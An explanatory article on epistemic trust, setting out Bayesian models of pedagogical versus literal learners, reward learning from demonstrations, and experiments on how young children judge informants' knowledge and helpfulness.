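# Epistemic trust and how learners who assume a helpful teacher can be misled

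## Why it pays to assume that a teacher is helpful

Epistemic trust is the willingness to believe an informant, meaning anyone or anything that gives a learner information, such as a parent, a robot, a chatbot or the author of a dataset. It rests on judging that the informant knows the subject and wants to share that knowledge. Children depend on this trust for much of what they learn, and AI developers depend on something like it when they train systems on people's examples and judgements.

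A trusting learner can accept what the informant says and also draw conclusions from why the informant chose this example out of all the true ones available. A learner who does this is called a pedagogical learner, while a literal learner uses only what the example itself shows. Pedagogical learners can learn from very few examples, but a mistaken, careless or hostile teacher can mislead them, sometimes using only true examples. Protection against bad teachers therefore means slower learning, and both psychologists and people who build AI systems would like to know how much slower.

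### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian inference is the usual mathematical account of learning from evidence. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses and a probability for each, the prior. For each hypothesis it also needs a likelihood, which is the probability of seeing this particular evidence if that hypothesis were true. It multiplies the two together and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The outcome is the posterior, the learner's belief after the evidence. With h for a hypothesis and d for the data:

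P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / (the sum of the same product over all hypotheses)

A learner cannot work out the likelihood of an example without assuming something about how it was chosen. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, distinguish three possibilities. In weak sampling, someone picks an object at random and then says whether it fits the concept. In strong sampling, someone picks at random from the objects that do fit. In pedagogical sampling, a teacher picks whatever will best help the learner reach the right answer. The same object can support a different conclusion in each case.

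### A robot and a photo

In reward learning, a branch of AI research, a system infers the goal it should pursue from human behaviour, because specifying that goal exactly is often too hard. People can give the system several kinds of evidence. In a demonstration, a person performs the task and the system infers the goal that would explain those actions. In a preference comparison, a person looks at two outputs and says which is better. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe reinforcement learning from human feedback as training a system to produce outputs that people approve of, as measured by comparisons or a thumbs-up. A person can also correct the system or show it an example of the finished result.

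In an example of the last kind, a person shows a robot one photo of what should end up on a tray. The goal may be "any cup", "anything red" or "only a red cup", and the robot starts out thinking each is equally likely. The photo can show a red cup, a blue cup or a red ball, but it must fit the goal. A person who wants any cup can therefore show the red cup or the blue cup, one who wants anything red can show the red cup or the red ball, and one who wants only a red cup can show only the red cup.

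The robot sees the red cup. What should it believe?

Suppose it is a literal learner, which treats the photo as a random draw from the true ones. The chance of the red cup was then 1/2 under "any cup", 1/2 under "anything red" and 1 under "only a red cup". Multiplying each chance by the prior of 1/3 gives 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Dividing these by their sum, 2/3, gives posteriors of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

Now suppose the teacher knows that the robot reasons this way. If the teacher wants any cup, the red cup photo would lead the robot to give that goal a probability of 1/4. The blue cup photo would lead it to give that goal a probability of 1, since a blue cup fits no other goal. A teacher who chooses photos in proportion to these probabilities shows the red cup 1/5 of the time and the blue cup 4/5 of the time. The same proportions apply to "anything red", with the red ball in place of the blue cup.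 For "only a red cup", the teacher always shows the red cup because no other photo fits.

A pedagogical learner calculates its likelihoods by assuming that this teacher chose the data. Multiplying these by the prior now gives 1/15, 1/15 and 5/15. Dividing each by their sum, 7/15, gives posteriors of 1/7, 1/7 and 5/7.

| Goal | Prior | Chance of the red cup photo if drawn at random | Literal learner's posterior | Chance of the red cup photo from the helpful teacher | Pedagogical learner's posterior |
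|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cup | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/7 |
| Anything red | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/7 |
| Only a red cup | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 5/7 |

Someone who would have been happy with any cup could have shown a much clearer photo, but this teacher did not. Weak sampling gives a third answer. If a bystander had picked one of the three photos at random and then confirmed that it showed an acceptable result, the red cup would have been equally likely under all three goals. The robot would have learned nothing, and its belief in "only a red cup" would have stayed at 1/3.

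### The recursion

The teacher's choice depends on what the learner will conclude, and the learner's conclusion depends on how the teacher chooses. Shafto and colleagues write this as a pair of linked equations, in which ∝ means "in proportion to":

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

The exponent α measures how strongly the teacher favors helpful examples. At α = 0, the first equation describes a literal teacher, who gives any true example without considering what the learner will infer from it. At α = 1, the teacher chooses each example with probability proportional to the learner's resulting belief in the correct hypothesis, as in the photo example. As α grows, the teacher becomes more likely to choose the single best example. With α = 2, the robot's belief in "only a red cup" would be 17/19 instead of 5/7.

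The photo example also stops after one round of reasoning, but it could continue. The teacher could allow for a robot that already reasons pedagogically, the robot could allow for that teacher, and so on. Each further round raises the belief in "only a red cup", from 5/7 to 8/10 to 11/13 and on towards 1. Shafto and colleagues run the equations until the answers stop changing. The equations can have more than one stable solution, so the researchers also fix the starting point, usually at random sampling. In the stable solution for the photo example, a teacher who wants any cup never shows the red one, so a robot that counts on this can't allow for a teacher who wasn't paying attention.

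Real learners may not work through every level of this reasoning. Shafto and colleagues say that their equations describe its end point, which the mind may reach without explicit recursion. In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) call the naive learner level 0, the teacher who plans for that learner level 1, and the learner who allows for that teacher level 2. They stop at level 2, partly because this is close to what people can manage. The robot that reaches 5/7 is a level-2 learner.

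### What the assumption buys

The gain is easiest to see when the photos repeat. Suppose the goal really is only a red cup, so the teacher can show nothing else, and the robot treats each photo as a fresh choice by the teacher. Over four photos, the literal learner's belief in the right goal rises from 1/2 to 2/3, 4/5 and then 8/9. The pedagogical learner's belief is 5/7 after one photo and 25/27 after two, which is already higher than the literal learner's after four.

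The improvement is smaller when averaged over the three goals. After one photo from a literal teacher, a literal learner gives the true goal an average probability of about 0.58. This rises to 0.73 if the teacher is helpful, and to 0.79 if the learner is also pedagogical. So most of the improvement comes from the teacher choosing well, and a learner benefits from this even if it never reasons about the teacher. The rest comes entirely from the goal "only a red cup", for which no photo is unambiguous. For the goal "any cup", the pedagogical learner does slightly worse than the literal one (0.83 against 0.85), because the teacher sometimes shows the red cup and the robot infers too much from it.

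Shafto and colleagues give a larger example, the rectangle game. A teacher has a rectangle in mind on a blank board and marks points as inside or outside it, and the learner has to guess the rectangle. To be certain, a learner who expects random points needs six particular ones, which could take a long time to turn up: four just outside the edges and two marking the inner boundary. A pedagogical learner can make a strong guess from two points at opposite corners. This comparison is slightly uneven, since a strong guess is a lower bar than certainty, but random points would be slow to support even a strong guess. Teachers can also help through the order of their lessons. *Teaching a Minimalist Machine to Discover Recursive Programs for Arithmetic* (2026) describes putting simple concepts first so that the learner can build later ones out of them.

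### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Paul Grice described the conversational version of this reasoning decades before anyone put it into equations. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) argued that talk is usually a joint effort and that listeners expect each remark to suit its purpose. He called this the cooperative principle and divided it into Quantity (say as much as the purpose needs and no more), Quality (try to say what is true), Relation (be relevant) and Manner (be clear). Listeners use these expectations to infer things that nobody has said. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, a driver mentions being low on petrol and someone answers that there is a station around the corner. The answer doesn't mention opening hours, but it would be irrelevant if the station were closed, so the driver concludes that it is open.

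Grice thought the same expectations held outside conversation. If I am mending a car and need four screws, I expect my helper to hand me four, rather than two or six. The red cup photo fits, because a person who wanted any cup but showed a photo of a red one would have given less information than they easily could have.

Grice's first reason for assuming that a speaker is cooperative was that people do in fact behave this way. They learned to as children, and they find it easier to tell the truth than to invent lies. He found this answer dull and wanted a better one. People who care about giving and receiving information have an interest in conversations that are worthwhile only if everyone broadly cooperates, so it would be reasonable for them to cooperate and to expect others to do the same. He said he was not certain that this argument could be completed. He also noted that a speaker who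 quietly breaks one of these rules is liable to mislead.

Developmental psychologists reached a similar idea by studying infants. In *Natural pedagogy* (2009), Csibra and Gergely consider how people can learn something general from a single event. Someone who is shown how to open a milk carton learns how to open that kind of carton, without having to see dozens of them. Csibra and Gergely call this a short-cut, and say that it relies on the "epistemic benevolence" of the person communicating. They propose that evolution has prepared human infants to take it. Infants recognize that someone is addressing them from signals such as eye contact or the sing-song speech adults use with babies, and then expect to learn something general. In one of the experiments they review, six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze to an object only if the adult had first made eye contact or spoken to them in that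 way.

*The cultural evolution of teaching* (2023) questions whether any of this is inborn. It judges the evidence unsound and notes that infants do not consistently prefer a direct gaze to an averted one. The mathematics applies either way, because it only works out what follows once a learner assumes that the teacher is helpful. Shafto and colleagues read Csibra and Gergely as describing the prior in Bayes' rule, an expectation that whatever the teacher is conveying will be general. Shafto and colleagues' own model is about the likelihood, meaning how the teacher picks the example.

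### Whether people reason this way

Shafto and colleagues tested the model on the rectangle game with 73 undergraduates. The 18 who played teacher put their inside points overwhelmingly in the corners (a share of 0.87, after adjusting for area) and their outside points close to the boundary (0.97). Learners who believed that a teacher had chosen two inside points drew rectangles with those points near the corners, while learners without a teacher did not. The comparison is imperfect because the learners without a teacher picked their own points and so saw different evidence.

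A second experiment fixed this. The concept was a typical length of line, and 84 people each saw three sample lines. Some saw samples that earlier participants had picked for teaching, and others saw random samples. The experimenters separately varied what they told people about the source of the samples. Believing that a teacher had chosen the lines led people to take the concept to cover a narrower range of lengths, whichever kind of sample they saw.

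However, the model did not fit every result. In the rectangle game, people who had never played teacher went against its predictions when they saw one inside point and one outside point, while people who had taught first matched them. A third experiment, on cause and effect, found two of the four predicted effects in people without teaching practice and all four in people with it. Shafto and colleagues suggest that people who have taught remember which examples they would use, so they don't need to do the full calculation. If so, learners may make the pedagogical assumption naturally but need practice to use it well.

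Children, too, draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues report that preschoolers whom an adult had deliberately taught one function of a toy found on average 0.72 of its three other functions, while children in the comparison groups found 1.15 to 1.3. In *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (2025), Zsoldos and Király again saw children try fewer kinds of action after a taught demonstration, but not when the children had found the function themselves.

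### Machines as pedagogical learners

Demonstrations can be ambiguous in the same way as the photo. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) describes a table with a green and a red block side by side and a blue block further off. A teacher wants to show "blue next to green". If the teacher moves the blue block over to the green one, the learner can't tell whether the goal was to put it near green or near red. Moving the green block over to the blue one makes the goal clear. The researchers trained simulated robot arms on a block-stacking task with 35 possible goals. The teacher earned an extra reward whenever it could have guessed its own goal from its movements, and the learner got a similar bonus for making its own goals easy to infer. Pairs trained this way learned faster than ordinary ones, especially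 when there were few demonstrations.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that a literal robot can fail to learn a human's goal at all, not just learn it slowly. In their example, a human and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the human has one of two shapes in mind. For the first shape, the only sensible next move is to place a block at the side. For the second, placing a block at the side or on top is equally good. The human places one at the side. If the robot assumes that the human is simply building, and its earlier belief in the first shape was b, its new belief can rise no higher than 2b/(1 + b). A belief of 1/2 rises to 2/3, but a belief below 1/3 stays below 1/2, so the robot goes on to build the wrong shape, and no move by the human would stop it. They call this limit an inference ceiling. The red cup photo has the same structure, since it also fits more than one goal and leaves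 a literal learner stuck at 1/2. A robot that expects the human to choose moves partly for what they convey can exceed the ceiling, and for the class of tasks they study, one round of such reasoning identifies the goal in a single step.

Yuan and colleagues applied the method beyond robots and short lists of goals, to learners that adjust continuous numerical parameters, as neural networks do. At each step the teacher picks one example from a small batch, and the learner updates on both what the example shows and the fact that the teacher preferred it to the rest of the batch. The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, this learner improves faster than one that ignores the teacher's choice.

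Most of these teachers were programs built to be helpful, but Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, used people. They asked 39 people online to teach rules about strings of characters, such as "exactly five digits", by giving examples. People tended to offer near misses, such as 1234A alongside 12345. Ouyang and Frank then modelled a literal learner, a teacher addressing that learner, and a pedagogical learner who expects such a teacher, the same three steps as in the photo example. In a favourable setting, the literal learner gave the correct rule a probability of 0.25 and the pedagogical learner gave it 0.8. In the least favourable settings, the two did equally well. The test was small, with only three candidate rules each time.

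About 6.6% of the labels that people supplied were wrong, and Ouyang and Frank suspected that these errors might especially harm a learner who expects help. The advantage of expecting help depends on the learner being roughly right about the teacher, and the learner can also infer what the teacher is like. Eaves and Shafto (2016), in *Parameterizing developmental changes in epistemic trust*, model this by adding an informant who prefers examples that lower the learner's belief in what the informant thinks is true.

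## Epistemic trust as a judgement of knowledge and helpfulness

Suppose someone points at an unfamiliar flower and says, "look at this gorgeous sobralia." *The pragmatic role of trust in young children’s interpretation of unfamiliar signals* (2019) points out that a listener can conclude that "sobralia" names that kind of flower only by assuming that the speaker is competent and honest. The listener would learn the wrong word from a sincere speaker who mixes up flowers or from a botanist who gives a false name as a joke.

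Epistemic trust rests on two judgements, and a learner can get one wrong and the other right. Knowledgeability is how likely the informant is to hold the correct belief. Helpfulness is whether the informant wants the learner to share the informant's belief. By this definition, a person who sincerely passes on a mistake is still helpful.

People can rely on something without judging it to be knowledgeable or helpful. They rely on thermometers, which have no motives. They can even rely on a habitual liar when a question has only two possible answers, by choosing the one the liar didn't give. Liking someone is also different from trusting what they say, since a patient can believe a rude doctor and ignore medical advice from a much-loved uncle. People also sometimes agree with others without believing them. Eaves and Shafto describe an experiment in which children went along with a group that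 called a shorter line the longest, but then used the line that really was longest to build a bridge for a bunny.

Some researchers think that defining trust as a judgement of knowledge and helpfulness leaves something out. *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions* (2018) contrasts the "evidential" approach, in which a child infers an agent's knowledge and intent, with one in which testimony also gives the listener interpersonal reasons to trust. For example, a friend who says "trust me" is asking the listener to do something besides weigh the evidence. The mathematical models use the evidential approach.

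### The parts of the model

Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, model a child who hears someone name an object. The model has five variables:

- s is the state of the world, here the object's correct label, out of n possible labels.
- k is the informant's knowledgeability, either yes or no.
- b is the label that the informant believes to be correct. A knowledgeable informant believes s. Any other informant believes one of the n labels at random.
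- h is the informant's helpfulness, either 1 (trying to help) or −1 (trying to hinder). In the previous section, h stood for a hypothesis.
- ℓ is the label that the informant says.

The informant chooses a label by considering what the learner will conclude from it:

P(ℓ | b, h) ∝ P_learner(b | ℓ)^h

When h is 1, this is the previous section's equation for a helpful teacher, with α set to 1. When h is −1, the equation inverts and describes an informant who misleads.

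The learner can't observe what the informant believes, so it averages over the possibilities:

P(ℓ | s, k, h) = the sum, over every possible b, of P(ℓ | b, h) × P(b | k, s)

Bayes' rule then gives a joint judgement about the world and the informant:

P(s, k, h | ℓ) ∝ P(ℓ | s, k, h) × P(s) × P(k) × P(h)

What a child learns from a label depends on what the child already knows. A child who knows that the object is a ball learns about the informant, while one who knows the informant well learns about the object. A child who knows neither can still learn about both when several people speak, because their agreement is evidence. Eaves and Shafto illustrate this with three informants who each point at one of three objects. If all three chose at random, they would agree 1/9 of the time, and four times in a row only once in 6,561. The calculation assumes that they choose independently, so it fails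 if they copy one another or share a misconception.

### A worked example with four labels

Eaves and Shafto also give a simpler rule for naming objects, which makes the calculations easy to do by hand. A helpful informant always says the label it believes is correct, and an unhelpful informant picks one of the other labels at random.

Suppose there are four possible labels, and the learner starts with a 0.6 probability that the informant is knowledgeable and a separate 0.6 probability that the informant is helpful. For now, each trait is a fixed yes or no. An informant who knows the answer is always right if helpful and always wrong if unhelpful. An ignorant but helpful informant states a guess, which is right 1/4 of the time. An ignorant and unhelpful informant states a label other than their guess. That label is correct only when the guess is wrong (3/4 of the time) and the informant happens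 to pick the right label instead (1/3 of those times), which also comes to 1/4.

The chance of hearing the correct label is therefore 0.36 + (0.24 × 1/4) + (0.16 × 1/4) = 0.46.

The table shows how a child's beliefs change when the informant gives the wrong label for an object the child already knows, such as calling a ball a shoe. The prior on helpfulness is 0.6 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, and the prior on knowledgeability is 0.6 in both.

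| Kind of informant | Chance of a correct label | Prior, helpfulness 0.6 | After one wrong label | Prior, helpfulness 0.9 | After one wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows, helpful | 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Knows, unhelpful | 0 | 0.24 | 4/9 | 0.06 | 1/6 |
| Doesn't know, helpful | 1/4 | 0.24 | 1/3 | 0.36 | 3/4 |
| Doesn't know, unhelpful | 1/4 | 0.16 | 2/9 | 0.04 | 1/12 |

With the 0.6 prior, the chance that the informant is helpful falls to 1/3, and the most likely explanation is that the informant is knowingly deceiving the learner. A learner with the 0.9 prior still puts that chance at 3/4 and decides that the informant probably didn't know the word, so would mistake a lie for an honest error.

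More wrong labels would eventually change the trusting learner's mind, but slowly. The learner with the 0.9 prior needs seven wrong labels before it thinks the informant is more likely than not to be a knowing deceiver, compared with two for the learner with the 0.6 prior. But the trusting learner can accept more from strangers, since it gives a new informant's first label a 0.64 chance of being correct, rather than the other learner's 0.46.

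The same method works for an object that the child can't name. Suppose a child with 0.6 priors has heard Ann name one familiar object correctly and Ben name one incorrectly. Ann and Ben now give different names for an unfamiliar object. The child should assign a probability of 0.86 to the name Ann gave, 0.03 to the name Ben gave, and about 0.06 to each of the two names that nobody said. The name Ben gave is the least likely because he may be trying to mislead the child.

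In this model, knowing whether an informant is helpful is more useful than knowing whether the informant is knowledgeable. Eaves and Shafto compare the two for a learner who knows one trait but is unsure about the other. With n possible labels, a helpful informant is right n + 1 times as often as an unhelpful one, while a knowledgeable informant is right n/2 times as often as an ignorant one. With four labels, the ratios are 5 and 2.

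People are rarely always helpful or always unhelpful, so the full model gives each informant a personal rate of being helpful. The learner's expectation about that rate has an average and a strength, and the strength works like a number of earlier observations. The model treats knowledgeability the same way. If the learner is certain that the informant knows the answer and the informant gives a wrong label, an expected helpfulness of 0.6 with a strength of 1 drops to 0.3, while one of 0.9 with a strength of 3 drops only to 0.675.

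### Fitting the model to three- and four-year-olds

Shafto and colleagues got those two pairs of numbers by finding the priors that brought the model's choices closest to children's choices in published experiments. For four-year-olds, the best values were 0.6 for both helpfulness and knowledgeability, each with a strength of 1. The model's predictions correlated with the children's choices at r = 0.82. For three-year-olds, the best value for helpfulness was 0.9, with a strength of 3. The researchers concluded that three- and four-year-olds may reason in the same way but start with different expectations about whether people mean to help.

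The evidence behind these numbers is thin. The search for the four-year-olds' priors used only two of the paper's four experiments. In one, informants had different records of accuracy, and in the other, a group disagreed with a lone dissenter. When the researchers fitted each experiment separately, the best value for helpfulness was 0.5 both times, which means no expectation of help. Fitting one experiment alone also lowered the overall correlation, to 0.72 or 0.63. The data therefore support a rough middle value more clearly than a lean towards trust.

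For the other two experiments, the researchers set the priors by hand. In one, children chose between their own preschool teacher and a stranger, and the researchers set both traits to 0.95 for the teacher. In the other, an experimenter warned children that a puppet was a "big liar" before it pointed to one of two cups as the hiding place of some candy. The researchers set the puppet's knowledgeability to 0.9, because the children had seen it look, and its helpfulness to 0.1. With these values, the simple version of the model gives a probability of 0.14 that the candy is in the cup the puppet points to. About 77% of four-year-olds chose the other cup. Their choices agree with the model's prediction for children who believe the warning. But the researchers had already turned the warning into a belief when they set the priors, so the result can't show how children form that belief.

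The comparison with three-year-olds has a similar weakness. The researchers raised the strength to 3 by hand, to represent a firmer assumption, and kept knowledgeability at the four-year-olds' value, so only the prior on helpfulness was free to change. The fit shows that a change in expected helpfulness can account for the age difference, but it could not have shown a change in how children judge knowledge.

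### From infants to adults

Eaves and Shafto (2017) let both traits vary and applied the model to many more experiments. They used 11 studies with 24 conditions in total, covering ages from 8 months to adulthood. For each condition, they tried 4,000 random combinations of priors and kept the five that best fit the results. They put these in a table with the participants' age and culture, how the informant communicated and how the experimenters measured trust. They used a statistical method called cross-categorization to estimate which columns were related.

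Eaves and Shafto had to add to the model for some studies. Babies can't say whom they trust, so the model assumes that they look longer at events they think are less likely. For a study about the size of mistakes, Eaves and Shafto added a network of 4,870 words linked by association. The chance that an ignorant speaker arrives at a word halves with each extra link between that word and the right one. Calling a lion a tiger therefore suggests honest ignorance, while calling it a clock suggests that the speaker is not trying to help.

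In the best fits, children at 18 months had a strong expectation that people would be helpful, with an expected rate close to 1. By five and a half years, the expectation was weaker and the expected rate was more neutral. Expectations about knowledgeability did not change markedly over the same ages. Eaves (2014) had also concluded, in an earlier dissertation, *Unnatural pedagogy*, that epistemic trust develops mainly because children's belief that everyone is helpful weakens. Eaves argued that children learn to learn from other people, without needing an inborn assumption that people are teaching them.

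The finding about helpfulness is better supported than the finding about knowledge. Eaves and Shafto acknowledge that the model points to helpfulness partly because they included a study designed to show how children come to understand deception. In the paper's printed sample of one fit per condition, the expected rate of knowledgeability ranges from 0.04 to 0.99 and sometimes differs greatly between children of similar ages. Estimates this scattered could easily hide a real change. Adults and 8-month-olds each appear in only one condition, so the trend effectively covers the years from 18 months to five and a half.

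The model failed to fit one result. In a study of which tool would best crush a cookie, Asian-American children were more willing than Caucasian-American children to go along with a group that recommended a mass of soft, fuzzy balls. Eaves and Shafto count this failure in the model's favor, because the original researchers thought the children were trying not to stand out. That explanation may well be right, but a model is hard to refute if its failures can count as evidence about something else. The bridge-building experiment gives the explanation some independent support, since the children in that experiment clearly hadn't believed the group they agreed with.

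### Is intent needed to explain the data?

A simpler theory is that children judge only what people know, which is the same as setting the prior on helpfulness to 1. A child who reasons this way treats any wrong label as proof of ignorance and expects the next label to be a guess. The child never expects an informant to do worse than guessing, so never has reason to believe the opposite of what the informant says.

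The two theories therefore make different predictions only in certain situations. In the example of Ann and Ben, a child who judges only knowledge would think Ben's name for the new object just as likely as a name nobody had said, while a child who also considers motives would think Ben's name about half as likely as an unsaid one. Many experiments let children choose only between the names they have heard, and then both kinds of child choose Ann's. A good test would therefore add a third name that nobody had said.

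The strongest evidence that children judge intent comes from the four-year-olds who looked under the other cup, because a child who judged only knowledge would have had no reason to do so. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the experimenter had told the children that the puppet *always* lied, so they could have reversed whatever it said without thinking about its motives.

Results from younger children are easier to explain without intent. Eaves and Shafto report that, in earlier work, a version of the model that considers only knowledge fitted three-year-olds better, while the full version fitted four-year-olds better. *Social Inference May Guide Early Lexical Learning* (2021) adapts the 2012 model to infants and leaves out informants who knowingly deceive, but still reproduces the pattern of results in two word-learning experiments. Both findings are consistent with the idea that very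 young children expect everyone to help. However, we can't use results like these to distinguish that expectation from having no concept of intent, because both would lead to almost exactly the same behaviour.

Evidence also suggests that judgements about knowledge develop with age. Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental shifts in children’s and adults’ use of informant accuracy and calibration*, tested children and adults with a machine that played music when someone put the right block on it. An informant recommended a block, either confidently or as a guess, and the evidence then favored the other block. Adults were more forgiving of an informant who had admitted to guessing. Their choices best fitted a model that tracked both accuracy and calibration, which is how well an informant's confidence matches their knowledge. Four-year-olds' choices best fitted a model that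 tracked accuracy alone, and three-year-olds showed only limited signs of tracking accuracy.

Gelpí and colleagues' model has no variable for intent, so a three-year-old who firmly believed that the informant meant well might look like one who was ignoring mistakes. But this omission can't explain the difference between four-year-olds and adults, which concerns how well informants know the limits of their own knowledge. Eaves and Shafto could not have detected this kind of change because their model has no variable for confidence. Their finding that reasoning about knowledge barely develops may therefore hold only for the simple question of whether an informant knows the answer.

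### Counting correct answers

Preschoolers seem to reason about what other people know, rather than only counting how often they have been right. Aboody, Huey and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Preschoolers decide who is knowledgeable, who to inform, and who to trust*, tested this with 64 four- and five-year-olds and two puppets, one of which had secretly looked under some cups. One puppet said which animal was under a cup and then lifted it. The other lifted the cup, looked and then said which animal was there. Both were right every time, so the children could not tell them apart by counting correct answers. But 69% of the children said that the puppet that spoke before looking was the one that had peeked, and 75% thought that it would know what was under the last cup.

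Five-year-olds can use a speaker's accuracy to judge a word they have already heard. In *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020) tested whether children learn more words from accurate speakers simply because they pay more attention to them. In the study, 42 five-year-olds heard two speakers use the same new word for different objects before finding out which speaker was accurate. Afterwards, 69% of the children chose the object that the accurate speaker had named, and more than half of those children mentioned the speakers' reliability when asked why. Extra attention to the accurate speaker can't explain these choices, because the children didn't yet know who was accurate when they heard the word.

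Children also form preferences when they can't count how often each speaker has been right. Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, compared a speaker who said things like "a dibleur is a dibleur" with one who said things like "a dibleur is a bird". The first speaker's statements had to be true, while the second's had not been shown to be true or false. Children as young as four preferred to learn from the second speaker, unless that speaker's claims were clearly false. Bernard and colleagues think children take the amount of information someone offers as a sign of competence. It could also be a sign of helpfulness, because a speaker who gives only empty definitions may know more than they are willing to share.

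The results of all three experiments are hard to explain if children simply count each informant's correct answers. But the results from Aboody and colleagues and from Schütte and colleagues show only that children reason about what informants know, which they could do without suspecting anyone of deceit.

### A general good impression

Children may instead decide that one person is generally better than another and trust that person about everything. Hermes, Behne and colleagues (2018), in *Children’s selective trust decisions*, found that this happens only in some situations. They showed 75 four- and five-year-olds pairs of puppets. When one puppet was strong and the other weak, children preferred the strong one even for naming unfamiliar objects. When one was accurate with words and the other inaccurate, they preferred the accurate one even for lifting things. But when one was strong and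 the other accurate with words, they chose the strong puppet for lifting and the accurate one for naming.

Only children who understood the traits made these more careful choices. The 46 children who could say which puppet was strong and which was smart tended to choose the right one for each task, while the other 29 chose at chance levels. This fits the argument in *Knowledge matters* (Sobel and Kushnir, 2013) that children judge testimony using what they already understand about the physical and social world.

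The model can explain part of this general good impression. With priors of 0.6, a single correct label raises the probability that the informant is knowledgeable to 0.78 and that the informant is helpful to 0.91. Children who expect an accurate speaker to be nice may be making a reasonable inference. But the model doesn't explain why someone who lifts a heavy sack would seem better at naming objects.

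### Why three-year-olds believe a liar

Shafto and colleagues argue that three-year-olds trust the lying puppet because they strongly expect people to be helpful. They acknowledge the simpler possibility that three-year-olds don't know what "liar" means. To support their own explanation, they cite a study in which four-year-olds preferred an accurate speaker to one who had merely drawn attention to an object, while three-year-olds did not. If three-year-olds already expect everyone to be helpful, they have less to learn from seeing someone label an object correctly.

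This evidence is suggestive at best. In the simple version of the model, one correct label raises the chance that the next will be correct from 0.46 to 0.84 with the four-year-olds' priors, and from 0.64 to 0.88 with the three-year-olds'. The second increase is smaller, as the explanation requires, but it should still give three-year-olds some preference for the accurate speaker.

Experiments that don't use the word "liar" are a better test. Eaves and Shafto describe one in which an informant pointed to the empty cup ten times in a row. Although the children saw where the prize was after each turn, three-year-olds were repeatedly misled, while four-year-olds were not. Not understanding the word "liar" may have contributed to the puppet result, but it can't be the whole explanation.

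It is still possible that young children find it hard to resist following a hint. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018), in *The Development of Selective Trust*, propose that children trust by default and that slower, more careful reasoning sometimes overrides this. The children who resisted an unreliable informant were older or had better executive function, which includes the ability to hold back a first response. Many children even followed misleading hints from a colored light, which has no motives to misjudge.

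Three-year-olds in the cup experiment were much harder to fool when the informant placed a marker on the empty cup instead of pointing to it. If following hints were just a habit, the marker might have worked equally well. The difference, which comes from a single study, suggests that children see pointing as a sign that someone is trying to help.

Eaves and Shafto suggest a way to test whether children learn from experience that not everyone is helpful. If they do, children who have met more unhelpful people should be harder to fool. Younger children who have older siblings or go to daycare should do as well as older children who spend most of their time with their caregivers. A study would also need to measure the children's self-control, since that could produce the same pattern.

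## What children do with unreliable and deceptive informants

Psychologists usually use one simple task to study how children choose between informants. Two people name some objects that the child already knows, and one of them gets the names wrong. They then give different names to an object the child has never seen, and the child decides whom to believe.

In *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, Koenig and Harris (2005) used this task in three experiments with 119 preschoolers. In the first, one speaker named three familiar objects correctly and the other named all three wrongly. Four-year-olds preferred to ask the accurate speaker about new objects and to believe her answers, but three-year-olds showed no preference. In the second, the unreliable speaker admitted that she didn't know the names, and both age groups preferred the other speaker. The third experiment extended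 the result to information the speakers gave nonverbally.

The three-year-olds therefore reacted only when a speaker admitted to not knowing a word. This is less dangerous than confidently using the wrong word, because it gives the child nothing false to learn.

### How many mistakes are too many

Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, made the speakers easier to tell apart and varied how often each was right. In their films, a man puts a brush on a table between two women in different colored shirts and asks each to name it. One calls it a brush and the other calls it a plate. The experimenter pauses the film, repeats both answers and asks the child for the right name. After four familiar objects, the child sees four strange ones, such as a part for a garden sprinkler. For each strange object, the child first says which woman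 to ask, then hears the women give different names, such as "dax" and "wug", and says which is right.

Forty-one children took part in the first experiment and 57 in the second. The table shows how often they chose the more accurate woman. Random choices would give 50%, and an asterisk marks scores that don't reliably differ from that.

| Correct answers out of four | Age 3, whom to ask | Age 3, whom to believe | Age 4, whom to ask | Age 4, whom to believe |
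|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 against 0 | 70% | 67% | 84% | 88% |
| 4 against 1 | 65% | 68% | 79% | 80% |
| 3 against 0 (first experiment) | 61%* | 50%* | 85% | 80% |
| 3 against 0 (second experiment) | 58%* | 55%* | 72% | 69% |
| 3 against 1 | 49%* | 51%* | 53%* | 62% |

Three-year-olds reliably preferred the better speaker only when she had made no mistakes. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that they trust everyone at first and stop trusting anyone who makes an error, so that a speaker with one mistake looks no better to them than a speaker with four. Protecting themselves this way would make them miss correct names. In the 3-against-0 films, one woman was right three times in four and the other was never right. If both kept to their records, a child who chose between them at random would learn the right name three times in eight, half as often as a child who always followed the better one.

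*Early tracking of informant accuracy and inaccuracy* (2009) found that three-year-olds did not prefer an accurate speaker to one who only drew attention to objects. This result also fits the idea that children of this age take accuracy for granted and react only to errors.

Other answers in Pasquini and colleagues' study don't fit their account so well. In the second experiment, they asked each child twice whether each woman was good at answering. Three-year-olds called the woman with three correct answers good 1.41 times on average, and the woman with one correct answer 0.55 times. The children had apparently noticed the difference but didn't use it when they chose, and Pasquini and colleagues say their account can't explain this. Each experiment also had only about 20 three-year-olds, so it could have missed a weak preference.

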